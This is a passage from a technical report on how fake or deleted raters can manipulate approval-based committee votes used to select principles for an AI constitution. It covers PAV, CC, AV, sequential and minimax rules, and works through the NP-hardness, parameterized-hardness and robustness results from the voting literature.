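The figure of 11 also assumes that every rater has considered every principle, which hardly anyone does on platforms like Polis. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) cites a Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan with 197 comments, where participants voted on fewer than 11 each on average. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, participants voted on at most about a seventh of the statements on average. If a platform showed each rater a random seventh of the statements and counted unseen ones as not approved, only about one fake rater in seven would see the target, so the attacker would need around 80 accounts to get 11 approvals.

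A developer would probably not count unseen statements as rejected, but the alternatives also have weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues prove that fixing in advance which statements people see is impractical. For some committee sizes, even a modest guarantee of representation would require a number of participants that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Their algorithm instead shows newcomers the statements that look promising from earlier votes, and it found representative committees on real data from Polis and Reddit with few votes per person. They note that one advantage of the fixed approach is that no voter can influence what others see. With the adaptive approach, fake raters who arrive early could presumably also influence which statements later participants vote on.

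### Adding raters compared with deleting them

Now suppose the minority is real. As before, 1,000 raters approve one list of ten principles, and 200 approve another. Under PAV the 200 get one seat, because 200/1 is more than 1,000/10 but 200/2 is less than 1,000/9. Someone who wants to give them more seats can add supporters of the minority's list or delete supporters of the majority's.

| Minority seats under PAV | Raters to add | Raters to delete |
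|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 101 |
| 3 | 176 | 467 |
| 5 | 634 | 761 |
| 6 | 1,001 | 834 |
| 10 | 9,801 | 981 |

For the second seat, adding a rater is about four and a half times as effective as deleting one, because each added rater raises the minority's side of the comparison by 1/2 and each deleted one lowers the majority's side by 1/9. This advantage shrinks with every seat and reverses at the sixth, where an added rater contributes 1/6 and a deleted one removes 1/5. A complete takeover takes about a tenth as many deletions (981 of the 1,000) as additions (9,801), though it's hard to imagine a quality filter that would justify deleting that many raters.

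Under AV, every approval counts the same, so the minority needs 801 raters whether it adds or deletes them. Under CC, deleting members of the majority doesn't help, because any committee with at least one principle from each list covers everybody, including those who remain after the deletions. But adding one rater who approves a single minority principle puts that principle in every winning committee.

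An outsider, who can only add raters, can therefore gain a few seats fairly easily under a proportional rule. A developer who can only filter raters out must remove many more people for the same gain. But 101 out of 1,200 is about 8 percent, well within the range of ordinary quality filters. It would be harder to find a criterion that removes members of the majority and spares the 200.

### Extended justified representation

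An attack on PAV needs few raters for the same reason that theorists like the rule, which is that it satisfies a condition Aziz and colleagues define as justified representation. If at least n/k of the n raters, including fake ones, all approve some common principle, the k-seat committee must contain something that at least one of them approves. The threshold is n/k because k seats shared equally among n raters come to one seat per n/k raters. AV can violate this condition at any committee size of three or more. Suppose there are k raters, one of whom approves a single principle while the rest all approve the same k others. Here n/k is 1, so the lone rater is entitled to representation, but AV gives every seat to the other raters' principles.

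Extended justified representation scales the condition up. A committee satisfies it if, for every whole number t from 1 to k, the following holds:

If at least t × n/k raters all approve the same t principles (and perhaps others), then at least one of those raters approves at least t members of the committee.

The condition makes its guarantee to at least one member of a group, and in a real group the other members may get much less. The guarantee is far stronger for fake raters, because they can vote identically. If they all approve exactly the same t principles, a committee that contains t principles approved by one of them contains all t. In the example with 1,000 real raters and ten seats, any rule that satisfies the condition must give the attacker one chosen principle for 112 fake raters and two for 250. PAV gives slightly more than the condition requires, which is why the earlier figures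 were lower, at 101 and 223.

Aziz and colleagues prove that PAV always satisfies extended justified representation, and that no other Thiele rule does. If a rater's j-th approved principle adds more than 1/j to the committee's score for some j, large blocs can crowd out a small group that deserves a seat. If it adds less, a large group can end up with fewer seats than its share. CC has the second problem. In one of their examples, 100 voters fill three seats: 98 approve a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. CC picks c, d and just one of a and b. If the last two voters are fake, an attacker has taken two of the three seats by adding only two raters.

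Sequential PAV gives every group, including a group of fake raters, a weaker guarantee than PAV does. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey of the field, compares the rules by how many committee members a group's raters approve on average when the group is large enough, and agrees enough, to deserve t seats. PAV guarantees an average of at least t − 1, while sequential PAV guarantees about 0.7t − 1 for committees of up to 200 members. For a group that deserves ten seats, the guaranteed average is nine under PAV and about six under sequential PAV.

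Choosing a different proportional rule doesn't solve the problem, because the proportionality condition refers only to ballots. A real group of 112 people with one shared concern and a bloc of 112 fake accounts can submit the same ballots, and any rule that counts only ballots must treat them alike. To reject the fake accounts without rejecting the real group, a developer needs information from outside the vote, such as proof of identity. The known conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness is a separate difficulty, which concerns real raters who misreport what they approve.

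### When a single approval replaces the whole committee

The limits so far are about forcing a chosen principle onto the committee. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, study how much the committee can change when one approval is added to or removed from one ballot. In the worst case, this replaces one member under AV, but the entire committee under PAV, CC, their sequential versions and Phragmén's sequential rule.

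For PAV and CC, the proof uses a single construction with two lists of k principles, a_1 to a_k and b_1 to b_k. For every pair (i, j), one rater approves a_i and b_j, which makes k² raters, and one more rater has an empty ballot. Each of the k² raters approves exactly one member of the all-a committee, so it scores k² points, and so does the all-b committee. These two committees tie for first, because in any mixed committee some rater approves two members and the second adds less than a full point. If the rater with the empty ballot then approves a_1, the all-a committee scores k² + 1 and wins alone. This one approval replaces every principle in the constitution if the developer's tie-break had favoured the b's.

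An empty ballot adds no points to any committee, so filling it in has the same effect as adding a new rater who approves only a_1. With ten seats, the example has 100 voters, and one fake rater changes all ten seats. This requires an exact tie between two committees with no members in common, which seems unlikely in practice. AV's good result applies to single approvals, but a rater can cast many. In the example with 1,000 real raters, the 1,001st fake rater changed ten seats under AV by casting ten approvals.

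Faliszewski and colleagues also find this fragility in satisfaction approval voting, a simple rule outside the Thiele family, so it doesn't come from computational hardness. Under this rule, each rater splits one point equally among the principles they approve. If one rater approves all the a's and another approves all the b's, all the principles tie. If the first rater also approves one b, each a's score falls slightly, and the b's win all the seats.

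Under AV, the smallest change that alters the result is easy to find. When there is no tie for the last seat, it is the gap in approvals between the last winner and the first loser. Under PAV and CC, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of changed approvals can alter the set of winning committees. The problem is also NP-hard for the sequential rules, but there anyone can check a proposed change quickly by counting again, which makes the problem NP-complete. Under PAV and CC, that check may be intractable.

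*Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2022) gives the proofs for the sequential rules. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some m sets in a collection contain every element exactly once. There are 3m elements and 3m sets, each set has three elements, and each element belongs to exactly three sets. In the proof for sequential CC, each set becomes a principle, and there are two further principles, p and d. The committee has room for all the principles that represent sets and for one of p and d. A large block of raters approves both p and d. For each element, another group of raters approves d and the sets that contain that element.

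All the sets always get in, but the order matters. Sequential CC stops counting a rater once the committee contains something that rater approves. With m extra approvals, an attacker can choose which m sets go in first. If those sets together contain every element, d's additional supporters are no longer counted by the time p and d compete, so p and d tie and the tie-break favours p. If even one element is missing, d still has a batch of supporters left and wins. The attacker must therefore solve the puzzle to change the committee. The successful attack puts each extra approval on an empty ballot, which is equivalent to adding m raters with one approval each.

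That proof concerns the smallest possible change. An attacker who can add slightly more than n/k fake raters can force one principle in under PAV or CC without any search, because calculating that number takes only a division.

### Experiments with random noise

The 2022 paper also measures how random changes to approvals affect the committee. Faliszewski and colleagues generated artificial elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. They gave all the voters in an election the same ballot, then redrew each entry with a set probability, so voters largely agreed in some elections and had almost nothing in common in others. They then added or removed a percentage of approvals at random and recorded how often the committee changed and by how many members. Each data point covers 200 elections.

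AV, sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule gave such similar results that their curves are often hard to tell apart. Sequential CC differed sharply from all three. Committees changed more easily when voters had less in common. They also changed more easily when voters approved about 30 percent of the candidates than when they approved 10 percent, which the researchers found somewhat counterintuitive.

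An attacker may need many more fake raters under AV than under sequential PAV. In an election the size of those in these experiments, 11 fake raters approving only one chosen candidate can force that candidate in under PAV or CC. Sequential PAV requires at most 30, while AV may require 101. The lightest noise in the experiments, when voters approved about 10 percent of the candidates, added roughly 90 approvals scattered over the whole election. Random errors rarely pile up on one candidate, so tests that use them can't reveal this difference and are better evidence about careless raters than about hostile ones.

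*Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) applies the same approach to votes on which public projects to fund. The result of a vote was often very fragile under one rule and robust under another. Robustness also wasn't related to the number of voters or projects, so a developer couldn't assume that a constitution is hard to change just because many people voted on it.

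## Why is it hard to find the best raters to add or delete?

An attacker who can write ballots that approve only the target principle can force it onto the committee under PAV or CC without any search. A developer who recruits from a panel can't write the ballots, and neither can a campaign that mobilises its members. Real raters have opinions on other principles too, so most ballots that help the target principle also help some of its rivals.

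Suppose the committee has one seat. The target p has three approvals, and its rivals a and b have four each. Four more raters are available, two who approve {p, a} and two who approve {p, b}. Adding both supporters of {p, a} brings p to five approvals but a to six. Adding one rater of each kind produces a three-way tie at five. The attacker has to add all four, which gives p seven approvals and each rival six, whereas two raters who approved only p would have been enough.

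Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, turn this into one condition for each rival. A ballot that approves both p and a rival leaves the gap between them unchanged, so only ballots that approve p and leave the rival out can close it. Write s(c) for the number of approvals that principle c has at the start. If every added ballot approves p, then p finishes alone in first place exactly when, for every rival c that starts level with p or ahead of it,

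number of added ballots that leave out c ≥ s(c) − s(p) + 1.

In the example, each rival leads by one, so two added ballots must leave out a and two must leave out b. Rivals that start behind p don't matter, because each added ballot gives p one approval and a rival at most one.

If p has only one rival to overtake, the attacker just has to count the ballots for p that leave that rival out. With fifty rivals, each available ballot helps p against some and does nothing against others, so the attacker needs a small set that together puts p ahead of all fifty. This difficulty disappears if each rater can name only one principle. As Lin (2010) points out in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, a ballot for p then helps no rival, so the attacker can add supporters of p until it wins.

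### Exact cover by three-sets

The standard hardness proofs use exact cover by three-sets, the puzzle behind Faliszewski and colleagues' proofs for the sequential rules. Given 3κ elements and a collection of three-element sets, it asks whether some κ of the sets contain every element exactly once. Here is an instance with κ = 3, which has nine elements and nine sets:

{1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 8}, {2, 3, 8}, {2, 6, 9}, {3, 5, 7}, {4, 5, 6}, {5, 7, 9}, {7, 8, 9}

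Taking {1, 2, 4} and then {3, 5, 7} leaves 6, 8 and 9, but the collection doesn't include {6, 8, 9}. The only exact cover is {1, 4, 8}, {2, 6, 9} and {3, 5, 7}, so starting with {1, 2, 4} can't work.

There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine sets, so a computer can try them all. With 60 elements and 60 sets, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20, and that number grows more than sixfold each time κ increases by one. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but the puzzle is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard in the restricted version that Yang uses, where there are 3κ sets and each element belongs to exactly three of them, as in the instance above.

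Like the proof that CC is NP-hard, the reduction translates each puzzle into an election, but it also sets a budget. The attack can succeed within that budget exactly when the puzzle has an exact cover. A fast method for planning attacks would therefore also solve every puzzle fast. Translating attacks into puzzles would show only that planning an attack is no harder than solving puzzles.

The proof must show both that an exact cover gives a successful attack and that a successful attack gives an exact cover. Without the second part, the election might have an easy attack even when the puzzle has no solution, so finding an attack would not show whether the puzzle can be solved.

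The reduction concerns the yes-or-no question of whether a successful attack exists within the budget. Finding the best raters to add or delete is at least as hard, because comparing the size of the smallest successful attack with the budget answers that question.

### The proof for adding raters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of control in 1992 with two voting rules that ask voters to rank the candidates. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, extended it to approval voting with one winner and proved that control by adding voters is NP-hard there. Given a puzzle with κ of at least 2, they build the following election:

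- The principles are the target p and 3κ rivals, one for each element of the puzzle.
- There are κ − 2 registered raters, each of whom approves every rival and not p.
- For each three-set, there is one available rater who approves p and the three rivals in that set.
- The attacker may add at most κ raters.

With κ = 3, there is one registered rater, who approves all nine rivals, so each rival starts with one approval and p starts with none. The attacker may add three of the nine available ballots, which are {p, 1, 2, 4}, {p, 1, 3, 6} and so on through the list. The table compares the exact cover with a failed attempt that adds the ballots for {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 7} and {7, 8, 9}.

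| Principle | Approvals at the start | After adding the exact cover | After the failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rival 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each other rival | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The failed attempt includes rival 7 twice, so rival 7 ties with p. Any repeated rival would cause the same problem, and only one of the 84 ways to choose three ballots avoids repeats.

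The first half of the general proof shows that the attacker can succeed if the puzzle has an exact cover. The attacker adds the κ raters who correspond to the cover's sets. The target p gains κ approvals, while each rival gains exactly one and finishes with κ − 2 + 1 = κ − 1, so p wins by one approval.

For the second half, suppose the attacker has put the target p alone in first place by adding at most κ raters. The attacker must have added at least one, because p starts with no approvals. That rater also approves three rivals, each of which now has at least κ − 1 approvals. To beat them, p needs at least κ approvals, and it gains only one per added rater, so the attacker must have added exactly κ raters.

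Now p has exactly κ approvals, and every rival must have at most κ − 1. Each rival started with κ − 2, so none can have gained more than one. The κ added ballots contain 3κ approvals for rivals, and there are only 3κ rivals, so each rival must have gained exactly one. Therefore, each element is in exactly one of the chosen sets.

The condition from Bui and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Each rival starts κ − 2 approvals ahead. At least κ − 1 of the κ added ballots must therefore leave it out, so it can appear in at most one.

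Lin also gives a version of the result in which p only needs to tie for first place. Each rival starts with κ − 1 approvals instead of κ − 2, so it ties with p if it gains one approval and beats p if it gains two.

The proof depends on each available ballot approving at least three rivals. If every ballot approves p and two rivals, the attacker can draw each rival as a dot and each ballot as a line between two dots. The attacker must then choose enough lines without giving any dot so many that its rival catches up with p. Lin shows that this is a matching problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The method doesn't work for ballots with three rivals because they can't be drawn as lines between two dots.

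Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, study a much wider family of voting rules and find the same boundary. When every ballot has the same number of approvals, the problem of adding voters can be solved in polynomial time if that number is at most three, and is NP-complete if it is four or more. Ballots in an exercise like the 2024 experiment, where participants cast dozens of votes each, would probably contain more than four approvals.

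### The proof for deleting raters

A developer who filters raters after the vote faces a similar problem. Deleting a rater who approves p can't help p win, so the useful deletions are of raters who approve rivals but not p. Each such deletion takes one approval from every rival on that rater's ballot, and the developer has to spread these losses over all the rivals that threaten p.

The proof for deleting raters is short when it starts from the restricted puzzle, in which every element belongs to exactly three sets. Each element again becomes a rival. Each of the 3κ sets becomes one rater who approves the three rivals in it, and three more raters in total approve only p. Every principle then has exactly three approvals, so all 3κ + 1 principles tie. The developer wants p to win alone and may delete at most κ raters.

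The example with κ = 3 has 12 raters. Deleting the three whose ballots are {1, 4, 8}, {2, 6, 9} and {3, 5, 7} leaves each rival with two approvals and p with three. Deleting {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 7} and {7, 8, 9} instead takes two approvals from rival 7 and none from rival 6, so rival 6 still ties with p at three approvals each.

An exact cover always gives a successful attack, because deleting its κ raters removes one approval from every rival and none from p. Conversely, suppose that p wins alone after at most κ deletions. Every rival started level with p, so each must have lost at least one approval. Each three-set ballot approves three rivals, so reaching all 3κ rivals takes κ such deletions, which leaves none for p's supporters. The κ deleted ballots contain exactly 3κ approvals, so each rival lost exactly one, and the deleted sets form an exact cover.

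The original proof by Hemaspaandra and colleagues works for any collection of three-sets, including ones where some elements appear more often than others. They give every principle the same number of approvals by having p's supporters also approve some of the rivals. These extra approvals are unnecessary with the restricted puzzle.

Deleting raters can be harder than adding them. Lin proves that when every ballot has exactly three approvals, the best raters to add can be found in polynomial time, but finding the best raters to delete is NP-hard. An added ballot approves p and two rivals, so choosing which ballots to add is the matching problem with dots and lines. A ballot worth deleting approves three rivals and not p, so the developer again faces the problem with three-sets.

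### Why the proofs cover AV, PAV and CC at once

Both elections have one seat, so AV, PAV and CC are the same rule here. They differ only in how they count a rater's approved members after the first, and a one-seat committee has only one member. Yang notes that the hardness of control for AV with one winner therefore carries over to PAV and CC. It also carries over to their sequential versions, because filling one seat takes a single step.

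The general problem of planning an attack for any committee size includes committees of one principle. That case is NP-hard under all these rules, so the general problem is too. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard for a committee of exactly 95 principles, which needs a separate proof.

With one seat, the difficulty comes entirely from choosing which raters to add or delete. Finding the winning committee under PAV or CC is hard in general, but when there is only one seat, anyone can find the winner by counting approvals and can check a proposed attack just as quickly.

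### A slightly larger budget

In these elections, finding the smallest attack can be very hard even when a slightly larger one is obvious. In the election for adding raters built from the restricted puzzle, each rival starts with κ − 2 approvals and appears on only three of the available ballots, so it can never finish with more than κ + 1. If the attacker adds any κ + 2 of the available raters, p has κ + 2 approvals and wins alone. With κ = 100, any 102 of the 300 available raters will do, but deciding whether 100 well-chosen raters would be enough means solving a puzzle with 300 elements. The US consultations on AI assistants cost about $7 per person, so at that rate the attacker could avoid the puzzle by adding two more raters for about $14.

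A larger budget can also help a developer who deletes raters. In the example with κ = 3, the developer could delete {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 7}, see that rivals 6, 8 and 9 still tie with p, and then delete {2, 6, 9} and {7, 8, 9}. This takes four deletions instead of three, but it requires hardly any search.

Two extra raters are not always enough. Bui and colleagues build harder elections from set cover, the problem also used to show that CC is hard. These elections start with no registered raters, so every principle has zero approvals. Each available rater approves p and every rival except those in one set, so p wins alone when each rival is missing from at least one added ballot. They also prove that, for elections in general, a polynomial-time method can find a set of raters to add or delete whose size is within a factor of the minimum that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals.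 No polynomial-time method can guarantee an essentially better factor unless P = NP. An attacker with money to spare may not mind adding several times as many raters as necessary, but a developer who needs an excuse for every deletion would probably mind deleting that many.

The difficulty of adding raters also depends on the pool of ballots being fixed. If the developer can invent raters in the three-set election, κ − 1 who approve only p are enough, one fewer than the budget allows, so no search is needed. Fake raters don't make it easier to plan deletions, because the developer has to choose among ballots that people have already cast.

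Both elections are also very unusual. In the one for adding raters, all 3κ rivals start with the same lead over p, the registered raters agree completely, and every available supporter of p approves exactly three rivals. In the one for deleting raters, every principle starts in a tie. If only two or three principles in a real vote were as popular as the target, the attacker could ignore the rest and easily satisfy the conditions for those few. We can't infer from NP-hardness how often a vote on AI principles would produce a hard election.

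## Does the difficulty depend on the rule, the goal and the size of the committee?

With one seat, AV, PAV and CC are the same rule, so the proofs so far don't distinguish between them. With more seats, the rules differ, and so does the difficulty of attacking them. Most of the known results come from two papers by Yang, one of which first appeared in a shorter version in 2019. The papers also cover two rules outside the Thiele family, satisfaction approval voting (SAV), where each rater has one point to split, and minimax approval voting. Minimax compares a committee W with each ballot A and counts the principles that are in one but not the other, |W \ A| + |A \ W|. The committee whose largest count across all ballots is smallest wins.

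In the table, "hard" means NP-hard, coNP-hard or both. It applies to both adding and deleting raters unless the entry says otherwise, and the easy cases assume a single target.

| Rule | Can the organiser find a winning committee quickly? | Forcing a target in | Keeping a target out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | Yes | Hard even with one seat | Easy with one seat, hard for committees |
| SAV | Yes | Hard even with one seat | Hard for committees |
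| PAV and CC | No | Hard with one seat; for committees, hard even with a budget of zero | Easy with one seat; for committees, hard even with a budget of zero |
| Sequential PAV and CC | Yes, with a fixed order for breaking ties | Hard at every fixed committee size | Easy with one seat, hard for committees |
| Minimax | No | Adding is hard even with one seat; deleting is polynomial for any constant k, but hard in general | Hard for committees, even with a budget of zero |

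SAV differs from AV even with one seat, because a supporter who approves fewer principles gives each of them a larger share of a point. Yang's proof for deleting raters uses this difference. The target has two supporters, one who approves one other principle and one who approves two others, so it has 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a point. Each rival has three supporters who approve three principles each, so it has a full point. Losing one supporter reduces a rival to 2/3, which is below the target's score. The attacker therefore has to delete a supporter of every rival within a limited number of deletions, which is exact cover by three-sets again.

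### Checking the result with a budget of zero

If the attacker can't add or delete any raters, the control problem reduces to checking whether the target is already in every winning committee. Under AV, counting approvals is enough. Yang proves that the check is coNP-hard under PAV and CC, even when no rater approves more than two principles and every principle has exactly three supporters. The proof covers every Thiele rule with ω(2) < 2ω(1), meaning that a rater's second approved principle adds less than the first.

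The proof starts from independent set, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of points joined by lines contains κ points with no line between any two of them. Yang uses networks in which exactly t lines meet at every point. Each point becomes a principle, and each line becomes a rater who approves the two principles at its ends. Another t raters approve only the target principle, p, so every principle has t approvals. The committee has κ seats.

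The following examples use two small rings and a committee with three seats. Two lines meet at every point of a ring, so p has two supporters.

| Network | Best committee without p | Its score | Best score with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of five points | Three points, two of them neighbours | 5 under CC, 5.5 under PAV | 6 under both |
| Ring of six points | Every second point | 6 under both | 6 under both |

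The ring of six contains three points with no lines between them, and these form a winning committee without p. In the ring of five, any three points include two neighbours, which share a rater. That rater counts for less the second time, so every winning committee includes p.

The general proof works the same way. If the network has κ unconnected points, their committee scores κtω(1), the most any committee can score, and it doesn't include p. If the network has no such points, every committee without p contains two principles that share a rater. Replacing one of the two with p gains tω(1) points and loses at most (t − 1)ω(1) + ω(2) − ω(1). The net gain is at least 2ω(1) − ω(2), which is half a point under PAV and a whole point under CC, so no committee without p can win. Under AV the net gain can be zero, in which case all committees tie, so the proof doesn't work for AV.

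Checking that a principle is in no winning committee is hard too. Yang's companion paper uses nearly the same election for CC but gives p one fewer supporter. In the ring of six, the best committee without p then wins by 6 points to 5. In the ring of five, the best committees with and without p tie at 5 points, so p is still in some winning committees. For PAV, where sharing a rater lowers the score by only half a point, Yang uses two raters for each line and 2t − 1 supporters for p.

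### The part of the difficulty that the organiser shares

The difficulty in both of these proofs comes from finding out which committees win, not from choosing raters, so a developer who uses PAV or CC faces it too. *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner for Multiwinner Voting* (Sonar, Dey and Misra, 2020) proves that checking whether a given committee wins under CC is coNP-complete. The developer therefore has no known short way to prove that a published constitution is a winning committee under CC.

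A developer who runs PAV or CC must have a way to compute the winner, and an attacker may be able to use the same software. The difficulty of computing the winner therefore gives little protection to a vote that the developer can count. The attacker does have more work, because they may have to compute the winner again for each set of raters they consider, while the developer computes it once.

Combining the two tasks may make the problem harder than either alone. The attacker must find a set of raters for which some committee containing all the targets outscores every committee missing at least one. Questions of whether some choice works against every alternative belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. Yang suspects that control under PAV and CC belongs to a much harder class than the existing proofs show, but leaves the question open. In *Very Hard Electoral Control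 Problems*, Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018) found that control is typically complete for Σ₂ᵖ under Kemeny's rule, which uses ranked ballots and whose winners are also hard to compute. They warn that methods that perform well on NP problems may not work on these.

Yang's companion paper, on the other hand, describes all the control problems it studies as obviously in NP. That can't be right for CC unless NP = coNP, because the constructive problem is coNP-hard even with a budget of zero. The remark looks like a mistake, but the hardness proofs don't depend on it.

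Bui and colleagues proved that, with one seat, a fast method can find an attack whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. The zero-budget result also implies that, for PAV and CC committees, no fast method can guarantee any factor unless P = NP. When zero raters are enough, any multiple of that minimum is also zero, so the method would have to determine whether the target is already safe, which is coNP-hard. Bui and colleagues name other voting rules as the natural next step.

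### Do sequential rules make control easier?

A developer can avoid the difficulty of finding the winner by using sequential PAV or sequential CC, which need only k rounds of counting. This requires a fixed order for breaking ties. Without one, different tie-breaks can lead to different committees, and Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, prove that deciding whether they all lead to the same committee is coNP-complete. In their experiments, ties were surprisingly common in elections of moderate size. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard to check whether a given committee is a winning one under sequential CC. A developer should therefore publish the tie-breaking order before the vote.

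Even with a fixed order, choosing the raters remains hard. Yang proves this for adding raters at every fixed committee size, including 95, which the one-seat proofs didn't cover. The proof starts from set packing, which asks whether a collection contains κ sets with no element in common. Its main idea is to give the target enough rivals to fill the whole committee:

- Each element becomes a group of k rivals. Every rival in the group starts with κ − 1 supporters who approve nothing else.
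- The target p starts with no supporters.
- Each set becomes an available rater, who approves p and all the rivals in the groups for that set's elements.
- The attacker may add κ raters, and p comes before these rivals in the tie-breaking order.

If the attacker adds κ raters whose sets don't overlap, p gets κ approvals. Each rival gains at most one approval, so it ends with at most κ. The tie-breaking order then gives p the first seat.

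If two of the added raters share an element, every rival in that element's group has at least κ + 1 approvals, so p is behind. Once one of these rivals has a seat, the raters it shares with the other rivals count for less, but p shares those raters too and loses just as much. Each remaining rival still has κ − 1 supporters of its own, while p has at most κ − 2 outside the group. The group has k rivals, enough to fill the committee before p gets a seat. Adding fewer than κ raters fails for a similar reason.

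Deleting raters is also NP-hard at every fixed committee size under sequential PAV and CC. The proof uses elections in which each rater approves at most three principles and each principle has at most two supporters.

### Does a small budget make the search easy?

With 1,002 raters and a budget of three, an attacker could test every choice of three raters to delete, because there are only about 167 million. With a budget of 11, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁵. A better algorithm might avoid this explosion. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the budget ℓ if some algorithm solves it in time

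f(ℓ) × (size of the input)ᶜ,

where f can be any computable function and c is a constant. The budget can make such an algorithm slower, but it doesn't affect the power c. If the time were 2^ℓ times the square of the number of raters, 11 deletions from 1,002 raters would take about two billion steps.

W[1]-hardness and W[2]-hardness are evidence that no such algorithm exists. W[1] and W[2] are levels in a hierarchy of problems, and a fixed-parameter algorithm for one hard problem at either level would give such algorithms for every problem at that level. Most theorists think such algorithms are unlikely to exist, much as they doubt that P = NP. A typical W[1]-hard problem involves finding κ items of which no two conflict, as in set packing, while a typical W[2]-hard problem involves finding κ items that together cover every element, as in set cover.

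Yang cites earlier results showing that forcing a principle in under AV is W[1]-hard in ℓ for adding raters and W[2]-hard for deleting them, even with one seat. Adding is also W[2]-hard, so these results don't mean that deleting is harder. This follows from the set-cover elections in the previous section, where the attacker adds raters so that each rival is missing from at least one ballot.

A small budget therefore doesn't make the search easy in general. Trying all combinations takes roughly as many steps as the number of raters to the power ℓ, and W-hardness suggests that the power must keep growing with ℓ under any method. These results don't rule out a much faster method, such as one that halves the power.

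Committee size can make the problem hard in the same way the budget can. Under PAV and CC, checking whether a principle is in every winning committee is coW[1]-hard in the committee size k. This is the counterpart of W[1]-hardness for questions where a no is easier to prove than a yes. With 275 principles, there are about 3.4 million possible committees of three, and a computer can score them all, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible committees of ten.

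### Keeping a principle out

Keeping one principle off a one-seat committee is much easier than forcing one on. To win, a principle has to beat every rival, but it loses as soon as one rival beats it. The following method for AV is this report's own calculation. The attacker takes each rival r in turn and considers only the available raters who approve r and not the target p, since each of them closes the gap by one. As before, s(c) is the number of approvals that principle c has at the start. If r isn't already ahead, the number of raters it needs to overtake p is

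s(p) − s(r) + 1.

The attacker works this out for every rival, discards those with too few suitable raters in the pool, and picks the one that needs the fewest added raters. Suppose p has 40 approvals, r has 35 and q has 30. Overtaking p takes six suitable raters for r and 11 for q. If the pool contains only four who approve r and not p, the attacker uses q. Deleting works the same way, except that the attacker removes raters who approve p and not the chosen rival. The method also works for PAV and CC, because with one seat they pick the same winner as approval voting.

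It doesn't work for every set of targets. If the attacker wants to keep out all but one principle, the remaining principle has to win, and forcing a principle to win is hard.

With k seats, principle p stays out only if at least k rivals finish ahead of it, so the attacker has to choose which k to promote. The attacker can't handle these rivals separately, because the same few added raters have to lift all of them above p.

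Yang proves that this is hard for AV and SAV even when every rater approves exactly two principles. Suppose there are four seats and two registered raters, who both approve p and one other principle. Each available rater approves a different pair of rivals, and the attacker may add six raters. Four rivals must finish ahead of p, which has two approvals, so each needs three, or 12 in total. Six ballots contain only 12 approvals, so all of them must go to the same four rivals, and the ballots must be the six possible pairs of those rivals.

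If rivals are points and available raters are lines, the attacker is looking for four points that are all joined to each other. Such a group is called a clique, and finding one of a given size is NP-hard. The proof also shows that the problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the sum of the committee size, the budget and the number of registered raters. Keeping all three small is therefore not enough to make the attack easy to plan.

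Deleting raters to keep a principle out is also hard for committees, and under AV it is hard even when every principle but one gets a seat. The attacker then has to put p alone in last place. In Yang's proof, κ raters approve everything except p, and every other rater approves p and some of its rivals. The attacker is allowed to delete all but κ of p's supporters, which leaves p with κ approvals. Each rival already has κ approvals from the first group, so it needs at least one more from p's remaining supporters. Choosing which κ supporters to keep is a set-cover problem. A developer who wants to drop a single popular principle from a long list could face the same problem, though a real vote would rarely be so finely balanced.

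### Why is deleting sometimes easier under minimax?

Minimax approval voting gives a single unusual ballot a lot of influence. In the eight-rater election, six raters approve {a, b}, two approve {c}, and there are two seats. The committee {a, b} differs from the ballot {c} by three principles. The committees {a, c} and {b, c} differ from each ballot by at most two, so they tie for the win and c is sure to get a seat. The result would be the same if 1,000 raters approved {a, b} and one approved {c}, so one fake rater could get c into the constitution against 1,000 real ones, however hard it is to plan attacks on this rule in general.

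Yang proves that forcing a principle in by adding raters is NP-hard under minimax even with one seat, where only the longest ballots matter. A principle wins if it is on all of them, and if no principle is, every principle ties. In the proof, all ballots are equally long, and the only registered rater approves p and many rivals. The attacker again faces a covering problem, because making p the sole winner requires adding ballots that include p and choosing them so that each of those rivals is missing from at least one.

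Deleting raters with the same goal is polynomial for any constant k. The attacker goes through every committee that contains the targets and every possible limit x on how far a ballot may differ from the committee. For each combination, the attacker follows three steps:

1. Delete every rater whose ballot differs from the committee by more than x.
2. Reject the combination if this takes more than ℓ deletions.
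3. Check that every committee without all the targets still differs from some remaining ballot by more than x.

If a combination passes, every winning committee contains the targets. If the attacker wants both a and b in the eight-rater election and sets x = 0, they must delete both raters who approve {c}. The committee {a, b} then matches every remaining ballot and wins.

Under minimax, the attacker never has to choose which raters to delete, though that choice is the only thing that makes the problem hard under AV. Each ballot is either within the limit or beyond it, and deleting one within the limit can't help, since it could only improve the other committees' results.

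Yang describes minimax as the first known natural rule for which adding and deleting raters differ in complexity. But Lin had already found the opposite difference when every ballot has exactly three approvals, where adding is easy and deleting is hard.

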